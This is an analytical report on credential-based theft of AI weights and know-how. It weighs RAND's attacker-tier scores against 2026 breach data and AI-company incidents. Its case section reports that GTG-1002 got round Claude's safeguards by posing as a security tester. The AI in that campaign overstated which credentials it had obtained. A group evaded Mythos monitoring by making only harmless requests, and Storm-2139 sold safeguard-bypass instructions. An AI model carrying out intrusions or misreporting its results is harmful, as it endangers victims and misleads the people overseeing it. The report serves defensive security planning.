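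A 5 for social engineering therefore means that the attacker has more than an 80 percent chance of making useful progress, but the chance of completing the theft may be far lower. In the hypothetical chain at an AI developer, the attacker had a 70 percent chance of getting a foothold but only about a 2 percent chance of getting the weights out.

Multiplying the scores for successive methods would also give a wrong estimate of the chance of a theft, because each score already takes account of whether the attacker can carry out any other attacks the method depends on. For example, expanding access depends on having some access already, so its score should include the chance of getting in. Multiplying it by the score for social engineering would count the first break-in twice.

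The scores are for attacks on an average technology company at SL1, the lowest of RAND's five security levels, which already includes ordinary MFA. If an attack targets a particular defence, such as a tamper-resistant chip, the victim is assumed to have that defence. Leading AI developers are probably better protected. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most of them may already follow the practices in the lower security levels. If so, the scores probably overstate what amateurs and lone professionals could achieve against these developers.

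A score combines the chances that the weakness exists, that the attacker can exploit it and that the attacker would choose to do so, given the cost and risk. Seizing a building by military force scores only 2 for the most powerful states because they probably wouldn't choose to do it, although they certainly could. Phishing does well on willingness because it is cheap, deniable and possible from another country.

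Nevo and colleagues are inconsistent about which attacker a score describes. Their note to the scores refers to an arbitrary actor from the tier, but their fuller explanation refers to the actor most capable of the attack in question. The difference is large in OC3, where an insider might be best at one method and a criminal gang at another. If the fuller explanation is right, there may be no single attacker in the tier with all the abilities in its column, and the scores overstate what a typical attacker could do.

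The ranges also hide differences between attacks with the same score. Attacks that work 81 percent and 99 percent of the time both score 5, so the three 5s for social engineering don't mean that a criminal gang is as good at it as the strongest state. Similarly, a score of 1 could mean a 19 percent chance of success or practically none.

### Where the scores come from

The scores are expert judgements, not counts of successful and failed attacks. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security, six from the security industry and two specialists in insider threats. The other 18 worked, or had worked, at companies building the most advanced AI models. They should know the likely targets well, but they would not all have seen the strongest attackers at work.

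The experts first rated the feasibility of attacks on the five-point scale. The researchers then showed them draft scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where the experts could debate with one another. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. An unchallenged score might therefore mean that the experts broadly agreed with it, or that few of them looked at it closely. People also tend to shift their own estimates towards a draft number they have been shown.

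RAND's researchers based the final scores on the "conceptual 'center of mass'" of expert opinion rather than a formula, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. They also set aside claims that evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a tier could not carry out an attack when several of its members had done so. This sensible check corrects excessive doubt more easily than excessive confidence, because a lack of known successes can't disprove a claim that an attack would work half the time.

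Nevo and colleagues think their study may also underestimate the threat, particularly from states, which may have methods that outside experts have never heard of. Their reason is that many of the national security experts said the public never learned about the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of. The scores alone don't show whether overestimation or underestimation is the larger error.

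The study's credential scores are probably among its more reliable ones, at least for the lower tiers. Experts differed relatively little about digital attacks, including those on credentials, and agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about states. Their agreement may come from experience, since security teams routinely deal with phishing and leaked passwords. They could still be wrong, because people who read the same incident reports can make the same mistake.

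### How repeated attempts change the odds

Each score applies to one operation, but a company may face many. If three independent operations each have a 50 percent chance of success, the chance that all three fail is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5 percent. The next table shows the results of the same calculation for the midpoint of each score's range.

| Score | Chance for one operation | At least one success in three | At least one success in ten |
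|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 2 | 30% | 66% | 97% |
| 3 | 50% | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 70% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 90% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Repetition helps low-scoring methods most, including those that RAND counts as infeasible. RAND treats an attack as feasible for a tier of attackers if it scores above 1, and generally assigns the defence against it to the lowest security level meant to withstand such a tier. A method that works 15 percent of the time scores 1 and so counts as infeasible, but five independent operations using it would have a 56 percent chance of at least one success.

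Assuming that operations are independent overstates the attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts. Part of the uncertainty in a score comes from the attacker not knowing in advance whether a particular company has the weakness. Suppose a method works 80 percent of the time against half of all companies and 20 percent of the time against the other half. One operation against a random company has a 50 percent chance of success. Three operations against the same company have a 74 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 87.5 percent if they were independent. The chance is lower because a first failure suggests that the company is one of the harder targets.

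In the extreme case, the method always works against half of all companies and never works against the rest. Three operations against one company then have the same 50 percent chance of succeeding as one operation. An attacker who would accept any AI company's secrets would do better to target three companies, with an 87.5 percent chance of succeeding against at least one.

Searches for exposed credentials probably come closest to all succeeding or failing together, because ten attackers who search the same public code will find the same keys or none. Social engineering attempts are more independent, since each new caller can reach a different employee on a different day. The number of attempts also depends on the attacker's tier. Amateurs are numerous and their attacks are cheap, so a company may face them regularly, but it may never face an OC5 operation.

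### RAND's second look, at research know-how

Two years after the study of weights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same five tiers to study the theft of AI research know-how. They consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing, and interviewed eight experts individually. The group included four security engineers, four security leaders, three hardware specialists and three specialists in human intelligence (recruiting and manipulating people). Only one participant was listed as an AI researcher.

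These experts judged social engineering and exposed credentials feasible for every tier, including amateurs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say such attacks require little technical skill because they succeed mainly through mistakes by people and organisations on the defender's side. The finding agrees with the 2024 scores, in which amateurs received a 3 for both methods.

A stolen or guessed login is a more serious threat to know-how than to weights, because one researcher's login may be enough to open the document that explains a new training method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an imaginary company where every employee can open any internal research repository. Compromising one account there, even a junior employee's, exposes the company's research in every field.

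The two studies differ on tampered software components. In the 2024 study, attacks through code that a company builds into its own products scored 1 for amateurs. In the 2026 study, experts considered software supply chain attacks feasible for every tier. One possible reason is that know-how is stored on many ordinary computers, any of which could run a tampered package. Such attacks may also have become easier between the two studies, or the experts may have answered a different question.

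The last possibility is real, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their scoring in two ways. According to one chapter, experts rated each attack from 1 to 5, as in 2024. According to another, experts judged whether each attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. Under the second method, a high score would mean that most experts thought the attack possible, not that it would usually work. If 18 of 20 experts said that amateurs could carry out an attack, it might score 5 even if all 18 expected it to fail two times out of three.

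The full scores might settle the matter, but they aren't in Appendix D, where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say they are. That appendix covers how to divide research into separate compartments, and the study's list of tables doesn't include one for scores. Readers can learn that two credential methods are feasible for amateurs, but can't compare them tier by tier with the 2024 figures.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave password guessing off their list of 44 attack vectors and give no specific reason. One of their inclusion criteria may explain why. An attack had to differ from those in the 2024 study or need some modification to apply to know-how, and guessing a password works the same way whatever the account protects. But this criterion doesn't fully explain the omission, because exposed credentials also work in much the same way whatever they protect, and they stayed on the list.

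The omission doesn't mean the experts thought guessing had stopped working. The researchers used "brute-forcing passwords" as one of the topics for sorting their notes from the workshop and interviews, and their imaginary company is vulnerable to credential stuffing. The 2024 scores are therefore still the better guide to password guessing.

### Has AI moved the tiers?

The 2024 scores describe what attackers could do at the time. Nevo and colleagues marked some attacks, including social engineering and password guessing, as likely to change very quickly, but not exposed credentials or expanding access.

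AI lets attackers in a given tier do more with the same time and money. RAND's OC1 attacker has several days and $1,000. In the German university experiment, automatically researching and writing a personal email cost less than three cents, so $1,000 would pay for more than 33,000 of them. Most AI companies have far fewer employees than that. An amateur who once had to choose between sending everyone a generic email and writing careful ones to a few people can now send everyone a personal email.

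That should raise the amateur's chance of getting a password, but it helps less with the next step, which is moving from an ordinary account to something valuable. If AI gives weak attackers a large advantage, it will probably do so by helping with this step, where the gap between amateurs and criminal gangs is widest in the 2024 scores.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to do this kind of work in attacks on about 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. The operators got round the model's safeguards by pretending to work for a security company that was testing its clients' defences. A few of the attacks succeeded.

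Credentials were central to the operation. Once inside a victim's network, the AI searched for passwords and keys, tested them on other systems and worked out which gave the most access. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people made a few important decisions, such as whether to move from reconnaissance to breaking in. The group relied mostly on ordinary, publicly available hacking tools.

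People still had to check the AI's work, because it sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery. An experienced operator can catch such errors quickly, but an amateur might waste days on them or set off an alarm by trying a false password. Models have improved since then, so this may now be less of an obstacle.

The campaign is better evidence about states than about amateurs. A state-sponsored group probably belongs in OC4, which already scored 5 for expanding access, so AI could hardly raise its score, but it can increase the number of operations. If people do only 10 to 20 percent of the work, and their time is the limit, the same staff could run five to ten times as many attacks. This calculation is rough because a share of the tactical work isn't the same as a share of the hours, and the 10 to 20 percent estimate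 comes from Anthropic alone.

More attacks would mean more successes, even if the chance of success per attack stayed the same. A state that once had the staff to attack only its most important targets could also find it worthwhile to attack small AI start-ups, contractors and individual researchers, many of whom have weaker defences than the largest developers.

The campaign's few successes don't contradict the high scores for states. It broke into only a small number of about 30 targets, well below 80 percent, but RAND's scores include partial progress, while Anthropic counted successful intrusions. RAND also assumed an average technology company as the target, whereas the campaign's targets included large technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it found them, which may have ended some attacks early.

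It is less clear whether AI lets an amateur perform like a professional. The operators of GTG-1002 built a system that broke each attack into small tasks and passed them to the model. Building such a system takes skill, but skilled people can package one for others to use, as criminals already do with phishing kits and infostealers. An amateur who rents one would get some of the benefit of an OC3 team's expertise on an OC1 budget.

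The scores for amateurs and lone professionals are therefore most likely to be out of date, especially for social engineering and expanding access. Adding a point to each would be a reasonable guess for 2026. The scores for exposed credentials may also need an extra point, since the malware in the Nx attack of August 2025 was already using victims' own AI tools to search for keys. The scores for password guessing probably need less change, because AI helps mainly with passwords that people chose themselves.

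AI agents that break into systems without anyone's authorization fit none of the five tiers, because each tier describes an operation that people decide to carry out.

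## Do breach records agree with the experts' estimates?

RAND's experts scored social engineering at least as high as every other attack method for every tier of attacker. But exploits (attacks that use software vulnerabilities) rank first in the two best-known annual reports on real break-ins. Both rankings could be right, because RAND's scores estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, while the reports count how often each method was the starting point of a successful attack.

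### What the 2026 reports found

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries. Verizon, an American telecoms company, gets its cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers, law firms and forensic companies. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers only investigations by Mandiant's own staff. Mandiant says these took more than 500,000 hours but doesn't give the number of cases.

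Mandiant publishes separate figures for break-ins to organisations' cloud accounts. They come from the same investigations as its other figures, so they are not an independent check.

The table's split of Verizon's breaches between criminals and states comes from *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary by the Russian security company Positive Technologies. The two shares add up to more than 100 percent, presumably because some breaches fit both descriptions. Mandiant classifies the groups it encountered instead of the cases, and it did not know the aims of 37 percent of those groups.

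| | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, ransomware | Mandiant, cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2024 to October 2025 | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Cases behind the shares | About 20,000 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Software vulnerabilities | 31% | 32% | 27% | 6% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Phishing by email (for Verizon, also by text) | 16% | 6% | Not given | 15% |
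| Deception by phone or in conversation | 6% | 11% | Not given | 23% |
| Password guessing | Not given | Not given | 20% | Not given |
| Access that another group had already gained | Not given | 10% | 30% | Not given |
| Everything else | 34% | 32% | 13% | 40% |
| Criminals and states | 87% organised crime, 15% state-linked | 41% of groups criminal, 16% espionage | All sought payment | 34% of cases had a financial aim |

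### Why the figures differ

The two companies count different events. Verizon counts a breach only if someone confirmed that data reached an unauthorised person. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40 percent of its investigations, so many of its cases might not meet Verizon's definition. Mandiant's cases also come from organisations that called in a specialist firm, and those organisations may have had more serious or more puzzling break-ins than most.

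Verizon leaves employees' errors and misuse out of its figures on how attackers got in, while Mandiant includes insiders, who account for 6 percent of its cases. Most of these insiders were North Koreans who had taken jobs under false identities to earn money for their government.

Whether a breach is recorded as phishing or as stolen credentials depends partly on what evidence survives. Mandiant typically records stolen credentials as the cause when the first evidence of an intrusion is an attacker logging in with a valid account. If an employee had typed her password into a fake login page months earlier and nobody noticed, the breach could be recorded as stolen credentials rather than phishing.

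Mandiant calculates its shares only from cases where it could identify how the attacker got in, and doesn't say how many it leaves out. Verizon seems to keep most cases with unknown causes in its total. Removing errors and misuse, which account for about 11 percent of its 22,000 breaches, leaves roughly 19,600, close to the 19,905 covered by its chart of entry methods. If half of Verizon's "everything else" consists of unknown causes, leaving them out would raise the share for vulnerabilities from 31 to 37 percent.

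The largest differences come from asking about the whole attack instead of its first step. Credential abuse was the first step in 13 percent of the breaches Verizon studied, but it played a part at some stage in 39 percent. The *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, used a broader category and found that "identity weaknesses" played a material role in almost 90 percent of the company's investigations. Depending on the question, the share of cases in which credentials or identity mattered ranges from 9 to almost 90 percent.

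### Have vulnerabilities overtaken credentials?

Vulnerability exploitation has overtaken credential abuse in Verizon's data for the first time in the report's 19 years. A year earlier, credential abuse led with 22 percent and vulnerabilities had 20 percent. Mandiant has ranked exploits first for six years running, but its share for stolen credentials also fell in the latest edition, from 16 to 9 percent.

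A change in Verizon's categories explains three points of the nine-point fall in its figure for credential abuse. Verizon now separately tracks pretexting, in which an attacker talks or writes back and forth with the victim and invents a story to win their trust. Some of those cases would previously have counted as credential abuse. Under the old categories, credential abuse's share would have been 16 percent, and vulnerabilities would have come first.

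Verizon's sample changed as well. According to SecurityWeek (2026), the previous edition covered 12,195 breaches, so the total has nearly doubled. Verizon recruited more contributors and collected more data in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns. A gang that uses one flaw to rob hundreds of companies can add hundreds of breaches to the sample that all began the same way.

By a rough calculation, the new data could account for the whole rise from 20 to 31 percent in the share of breaches caused by vulnerabilities. If vulnerabilities still caused 20 percent of 12,195 breaches like those in the previous edition, the total would reach 31 percent if they caused about 45 percent of the other 9,800. That is plausible, since Mandiant attributes 51 percent of its cases in Europe, the Middle East and Africa to exploits. Verizon doesn't publish the figures that would show how much of the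 rise came from the new data.

Verizon's explanation is that companies have more flaws than they can fix. It looked at flaws that the American cybersecurity agency CISA lists as known targets of attackers. The typical company had 16 of these to fix in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. Companies fully fixed only 26 percent of them, down from 38 percent, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days.

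CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blame slow patching more than they blame AI. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), emphasizes AI more but acknowledges that the data predate the latest models. Mandiant says it does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI".

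Slow patching can't be the whole explanation. The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, and attackers probably used all three before a fix existed. At least four groups seem to have exploited the SAP flaw before SAP released its fix, and six more joined in afterward. Faster patching could have stopped only the later attacks.

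The ranking also depends on how the methods are grouped. In Verizon's data, phishing, pretexting and credential abuse together were the starting point for 35 percent of breaches, slightly more than vulnerabilities were. The comparison is rough because some phishing messages deliver malware instead of asking for a password. Across all of Mandiant's cases, the equivalent total is 26 percent, less than the 32 percent for exploits.

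For cloud break-ins, the total is 54 percent, compared with 6 percent for exploits. One likely reason is that cloud providers maintain much of the software, which leaves their customers' logins as the easier target. The cloud figures may be closer than the overall figures to the risks faced by an AI developer that keeps its code and models on rented computers.

Attackers are also changing how they deceive people. Email phishing was the starting point in 22 percent of Mandiant's cases in 2022, 17 percent in 2023, 14 percent in 2024 and 6 percent in 2025, while voice phishing rose to become the second most common starting point. Verizon's figure for phishing stayed at 16 percent, so email phishing may not have declined everywhere.

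### Why a share of breaches is not a chance of success

Suppose attackers run 1,000 phishing operations, each with a 5 percent chance of success, and 50 exploit operations, each with a 60 percent chance.

| Method | Operations | Chance of success | Breaches | Share of breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 62.5% |
| Exploits | 50 | 60% | 30 | 37.5% |

Phishing causes most of the breaches, although each exploit operation is 12 times as likely to succeed as a phishing operation. A method's share of breaches depends on how often attackers try it as well as how often it works.

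A method's share of breaches can also change when its chance of success stays the same. If attackers ran only 500 phishing operations the next year, those would cause 25 breaches. Phishing's share would drop to 45 percent, and exploits would overtake it without becoming any more effective.

The same reasoning applies to Verizon's figures, in which exploited vulnerabilities began about 2.4 times as many breaches as credential abuse did. If attackers tried both equally often, exploits were 2.4 times as likely to succeed. But if attackers made five exploit attempts for every credential attempt, credential attempts were about twice as likely to succeed. Neither report includes failed attempts, so we can't tell from them which ratio of attempts is closer to the truth.

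Phishing simulations record failed attempts as well as successful ones, so they can be used to calculate a success rate. Verizon reports that the median success rate in simulated attacks by phone and text message was 40 percent higher than in those by email. These rates measure only the chance of fooling someone in a test, and the phone and text figure comes from just 35 campaigns.

Breach records can't confirm or refute an individual RAND score. Even a method with RAND's lowest score could cause thousands of breaches if attackers used it often enough. RAND also counts partial progress as success, while Verizon counts only attacks that exposed data. But the records can show that a method has worked for a certain kind of attacker, and results that differ greatly from what RAND's scores suggest are worth explaining.

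### How the ranking fares for criminals

RAND gives the tier that includes criminal gangs a 5 for social engineering and for expanding access, a 4 for exposed credentials and software flaws, and a 3 for password guessing. Mandiant's ransomware cases are the best sample for testing this ranking, since all the attackers wanted money. At first glance they contradict it, because password guessing began 20 percent of the cases, twice the share for stolen credentials, while email and voice phishing could account for at most 3 percent.

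Some of the missing social engineering is probably in the 30 percent of ransomware cases that began with access another group had already gained. Mandiant says the first group in these cases most often got in through a web compromise, such as a hacked website or a malicious advertisement. Some of these web compromises trick people into installing malware, which fits RAND's definition of social engineering.

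In one case, a visit to a hacked website led to an infection with FAKEUPDATES, malware that poses as a browser update. About 70 minutes later, one criminal group handed its access to another, which began working in the network 45 minutes after that. The second group collected more credentials, moved through the network and stole terabytes of data, an amount on the scale of a large model's weights. It then destroyed the backups and installed ransomware.

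Password guessing may work well for ransomware gangs because it takes little effort and they can choose their victims. A gang that tries passwords on thousands of companies' remote-access systems needs only a few of those systems to lack MFA. Mandiant describes a group that entered networks with stolen or guessed remote-access passwords and then installed the Qilin ransomware. RAND's score assumes that the target uses MFA, which makes the same attempt less likely to work.

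The cloud cases, which include the 2025 Salesforce thefts, fit RAND's order better because voice phishing is the most common method and exploits are far less common. Mandiant also found criminals bribing employees and contractors for their credentials, which supports RAND's view that gangs can do this.

### What the records show about states

RAND gives standard state operations the same score, 5, for social engineering, exposed credentials, expanding access and software flaws. Because the four scores are tied, they can't be tested against a list of which method came first in most breaches.

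Neither company reports entry methods separately for state-linked cases. The closest substitute is to use Verizon's figures to compare sectors where espionage is common with sectors where it is rare.

| Sector | Breaches with an espionage motive | Began with vulnerabilities | Began with phishing | Began with credential abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public administration | 33% | 40% | 20% | 8% |
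| Education | 21% | 34% | 22% | 8% |
| Retail | 19% | 42% | 9% | 14% |
| Manufacturing | 15% | 38% | 13% | 11% |
| Finance | 3% | 22% | 20% | 15% |
| Healthcare | 2% | 20% | 14% | 11% |

Vulnerabilities are about twice as prominent in the sectors with more espionage, which suggests that spies rely on them more than criminals do. But suppliers and other third parties also played a part in 68 percent of retail breaches and 61 percent of manufacturing ones, compared with about a third in finance and healthcare. A flaw in widely used business software could therefore produce the same pattern without espionage.

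Mandiant's descriptions of individual cases are more informative. A Chinese group whose activity resembles that of the hackers known as Salt Typhoon gets in through flaws in routers and remote-access devices, then captures the logins that pass through them. Another, which Mandiant calls UNC6201, copied entire virtual machines that held passwords and used the credentials to pose as an administrator. A suspected Iranian group relied on spearphishing and on the accounts of its targets' suppliers.

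In these three campaigns, and a fourth that Mandiant attributes to an unnamed group, the attackers posed as legitimate users and stayed in some networks for years. This supports RAND's high score for expanding access. If a spy enters through a flaw and then relies on stolen logins, a list of first steps records only the exploit.

Figures on attackers gaining greater permissions show a similar pattern. According to *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) by CIS, an American non-profit, 83 percent of the incidents in which attackers gained such permissions involved no software flaw. CIS says these attackers often rely instead on stolen credentials, excessive permissions and badly configured systems.

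### What if the best operations are never found?

Breach records leave out operations that nobody discovered, and these are unlikely to resemble the ones that were found. Ransomware gangs have to reveal themselves to get paid, and in 44 percent of Mandiant's ransomware cases the victim learned of the attack from the attacker. Spies benefit from staying hidden, and the median time before discovery was 122 days for espionage, compared with nine days for ransomware.

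Even after discovering an intrusion, investigators may be unable to establish how the attacker got in. The attackers in UNC6201's campaign stayed for an average of about 393 days, but many organisations keep their logs for only 90, so the evidence of entry is often gone by the time anyone looks. Because Mandiant leaves out cases with an unknown entry method, its shares probably underrepresent the attackers who stayed longest among those it found.

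Relatively few undetected operations could put stolen credentials ahead of exploits. Of every 100 cases in which Mandiant identified the entry method, 32 began with exploits and nine with stolen credentials. If another 23 operations had gone undetected and all had begun with stolen credentials, the two methods would be tied, but if the undetected operations were split evenly between the two, exploits would still lead by 23.

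Breach records may undercount either credential theft or exploits. Credential theft is easy to miss because an attacker with a valid login looks like an employee. Exploits against routers and similar devices are also easy to miss, because security software often can't run on those devices.

The objection applies least to the findings about criminals who demand payment. It also doesn't change the recorded cases in which states entered networks through guessed passwords (as in the Microsoft intrusion), phishing and software flaws. An AI company therefore can't assume that a state will need a rare or expensive method.

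The objection does mean that the records can't show that states prefer exploits to credentials. It also weakens evidence about trends. Between 2024 and 2025, espionage groups rose from 8 to 16 percent of the groups Mandiant encountered, but this may only mean that investigators found more of them. A method may rarely appear in known state operations because investigators seldom detect it, so the records also don't justify lowering RAND's scores for states.

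## What have stolen credentials reached at AI companies so far?

Breach reports group AI developers with other companies, so the evidence about AI developers comes from individual cases. In the public cases, people have used stolen, leaked or borrowed credentials to run models without permission and to access internal code and data. No outsider is publicly known to have used a stolen credential to take the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time).

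| Case | Credential | What the intruder could reach | Main thing still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139, 2024 | Customers' API keys | AI models hosted by Microsoft | How the group got all the keys |
| xAI, 2025 | Two API keys in public code | Dozens of private models | Whether anyone misused the keys |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A contractor's login | A model that Anthropic had withheld from general release | Whether the contractor took part willingly |
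| OpenAI, early 2023 | Unknown | A staff discussion forum | How the hacker got in |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Session tokens | Internal code | How much further the access went |
| Hugging Face, 2024 | Unknown | Keys that customers had stored | The cause and the number of keys |
| Mercor, March 2026 | Keys and tokens collected by malware | Data on contractors and clients | How much it revealed about clients' models |

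In the 2023 OpenAI case and the Hugging Face case, nobody has said publicly how the intruder got in, so a stolen credential is only one possibility.

### Customers' keys and the trade in model access

Criminals have made a business of using stolen credentials to run hosted models. In May 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who stole cloud credentials and checked which AI services they could use with them. Sysdig called the practice "LLMjacking". It estimated that a thief who ran Anthropic's models at the account's full limit could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day.

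In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia court, alleging that they had stolen API keys from customers of its Azure OpenAI service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft, which calls the group Storm-2139, some members built software for using the stolen keys, and others sold access along with instructions for getting round the models' restrictions. Buyers used the access to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had identified two more in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations.

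In its original complaint, Microsoft alleged systematic theft but said that exactly how the group had obtained all the keys was unknown. In February, it said the group had used customer credentials scraped from public sources, which would make this a case of exposed credentials. Both are a plaintiff's claims, but Microsoft runs the service and could check its own records.

The thieves took these keys from customers, so the case doesn't show that anyone got into Microsoft's or OpenAI's own systems.

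### Keys to xAI's private models

A developer's internal key can give access to models that customers are not allowed to use. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had left such a key in public code on GitHub for two months. Anyone who found it could have sent requests to private models, some of which xAI had apparently built to work with internal data from SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter/X. GitGuardian said it had warned the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April.

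In July, Marko Elez, who worked for DOGE, the American government's cost-cutting office, published a script containing another xAI key. The key gave access to at least 52 models, including one that xAI had created on 9 July, according to TechRadar's *DOGE employee leaks private xAI API key from sensitive database*. KrebsOnSecurity's *DOGE Denizen Marko Elez Leaked API Key for xAI* (2025) says that a DOGE employee was also responsible for the first leak, though KrebsOnSecurity's May report had described that person as a member of xAI's technical staff. Both descriptions could be true, since several of Musk's employees also worked for DOGE.

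There is no public evidence that anyone misused either key. A thief who can query a model trained on a company's documents might get it to repeat parts of them, and might get more from a model that can look documents up. Nobody has published a test of this on xAI's models.

Attackers needed no skill beyond searching public code to find these leaks, which fits RAND's score of 3 for amateurs using exposed credentials. Philippe Caturegli, the security consultant who publicised the first leak, blamed the second on "a broken security culture" where it originated.

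### The contractor and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them. Access went to 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and about 40 other organisations, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

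Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documentation it had viewed. The group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, so the access is hard to dispute, but the account of how the group got in rests mainly on the unnamed person.

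Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes that account. The person already had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software through contract work for a company that Bloomberg did not name. The group then guessed the new model's online address from the format Anthropic had used for other models. Details of that format had leaked in a breach at Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI developers with training data.

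Other outlets describe the contractor's part differently. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) says in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the contractor belonged to the group. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the same and adds that the group used this member's "access credentials". Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the contractor got in first and then gave colleagues access to the model.

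Breached.Company's *Mythos Inside* says the contractor's credentials "still functioned", which suggests that the contract had ended, but The Next Web describes the contractor as still employed. Breached.Company also gives the wrong launch date. All these outlets draw on Bloomberg's report, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation. None of them gives evidence that anyone took the login without the contractor's consent.

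If the contractor was a willing member, their own use of Mythos was insider misuse. The other members used someone else's access, which is closer to credential compromise, although the owner lent them the credential. In either case, guessing the address should not have been enough to get in. The system apparently accepted permission to use other Anthropic models as permission to use Mythos, so the fault lay partly in authorization. Neither security training for the contractor nor a security key would have fixed that.

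Anthropic confirmed less than the headlines suggest. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment or affected its own systems. On 22 April, Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, reported that the investigation was continuing and that it was unclear which vendor was involved. The unnamed person also claimed that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models, a claim that Anthropic's statement neither confirmed nor denied.

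The group said it avoided cybersecurity requests and asked for harmless things, such as simple websites, so that Anthropic would not notice. It still had access when Bloomberg's report appeared, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Monitoring for dangerous requests is a poor way to catch unauthorised users who don't make them.

David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people probably had access through the partner companies. For example, if 2,000 people had access and each had a 0.1 percent chance of sharing or losing it, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 86 percent.

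Lindner also said that if a forum group could breach the model, China must already have done so. That inference is much weaker. China could probably have recruited or deceived a contractor too, as could any other capable state, but there is no public evidence that any of them did.

### From OpenAI's forums to its code

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from an online forum for employees, according to two unnamed people who spoke to *The New York Times*. They said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The *Times* report, reprinted in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), does not explain how the hacker got in.

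An OpenAI spokeswoman later acknowledged the incident in a statement quoted by Blaze News, saying the company had "addressed and shared with our board" what happened, but she gave no technical details. She was replying to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee who had warned the board that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. She disputed his description of the company's security.

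Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worry about targets like this forum, because staff explain ideas there in plain language. How much the hacker gained is unknown. A stolen discussion could have saved a competitor months of failed experiments, or it could have covered methods that other companies already used.

In July 2026, three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's internal code through a different forum, the public one for developers. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* describes how they exploited an outdated component to take control of the forum's server and the session tokens on it. A flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on then let them use the tokens to pose as an OpenAI employee whose account was connected to the private code. They proposed a harmless change to the code to prove they had access, reported the flaws and stopped.

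Control of a forum server would have been of little use to the researchers without the tokens, which also let them skip MFA. Classified by its first step, though, this attack would count as an exploit, like those that lead Verizon's and Mandiant's rankings.

The attack took less than 72 hours and less than $3,000 worth of AI use, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). That is well within the several weeks and $10,000 that RAND allows a lone professional attacker in its OC2 category. RAND gives such an attacker a score of 4 for attacking software that the owner hasn't updated, so the success is less surprising than it looks.

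The comparison has limits, since Hacktron had three specialists instead of one. Their version of Claude also had fewer restrictions on cyberattacks than the public one, because Anthropic relaxes them for approved researchers. They needed Claude Opus 5 to write the exploit after attempts with Opus 4.8 failed. An attacker with the same skill but an older model might have needed much longer.

Most of the technical detail comes from Hacktron, which benefits from the publicity. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500 and said that the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding". OpenAI therefore accepts that the login flaw was real, but it has not described the flaw publicly.

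In October 2026 another start-up, Cathedral, got into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's AI agents found a way in within 12 hours, after its human researchers had failed for several days. The agents read meeting transcripts, salary information and messages from Slack, a workplace chat service. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of systems, but said the start-up had not reached source code or weights.

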